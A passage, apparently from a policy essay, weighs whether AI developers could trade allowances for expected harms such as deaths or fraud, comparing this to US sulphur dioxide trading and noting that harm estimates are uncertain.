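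If D took over part of C's duty, preventing one more death while C prevented one fewer, the total would stay the same and the two companies would save $26 million between them. The United States used this approach for sulphur dioxide from power stations, letting companies that cut emissions below their allowance sell the unused part. Trading within a single harm needs no exchange rate with other harms, and it restores the reward for safeguards that go beyond the limit.

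Trading would suit fraud better than deaths. One stolen dollar is much like another, but C's and D's victims might live in different countries, and few people would accept that a company could buy the right to put them in danger. Power stations also had monitors in their chimneys to measure emissions, whereas developers would be trading estimates. Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack succeeds differ by a factor of seven.
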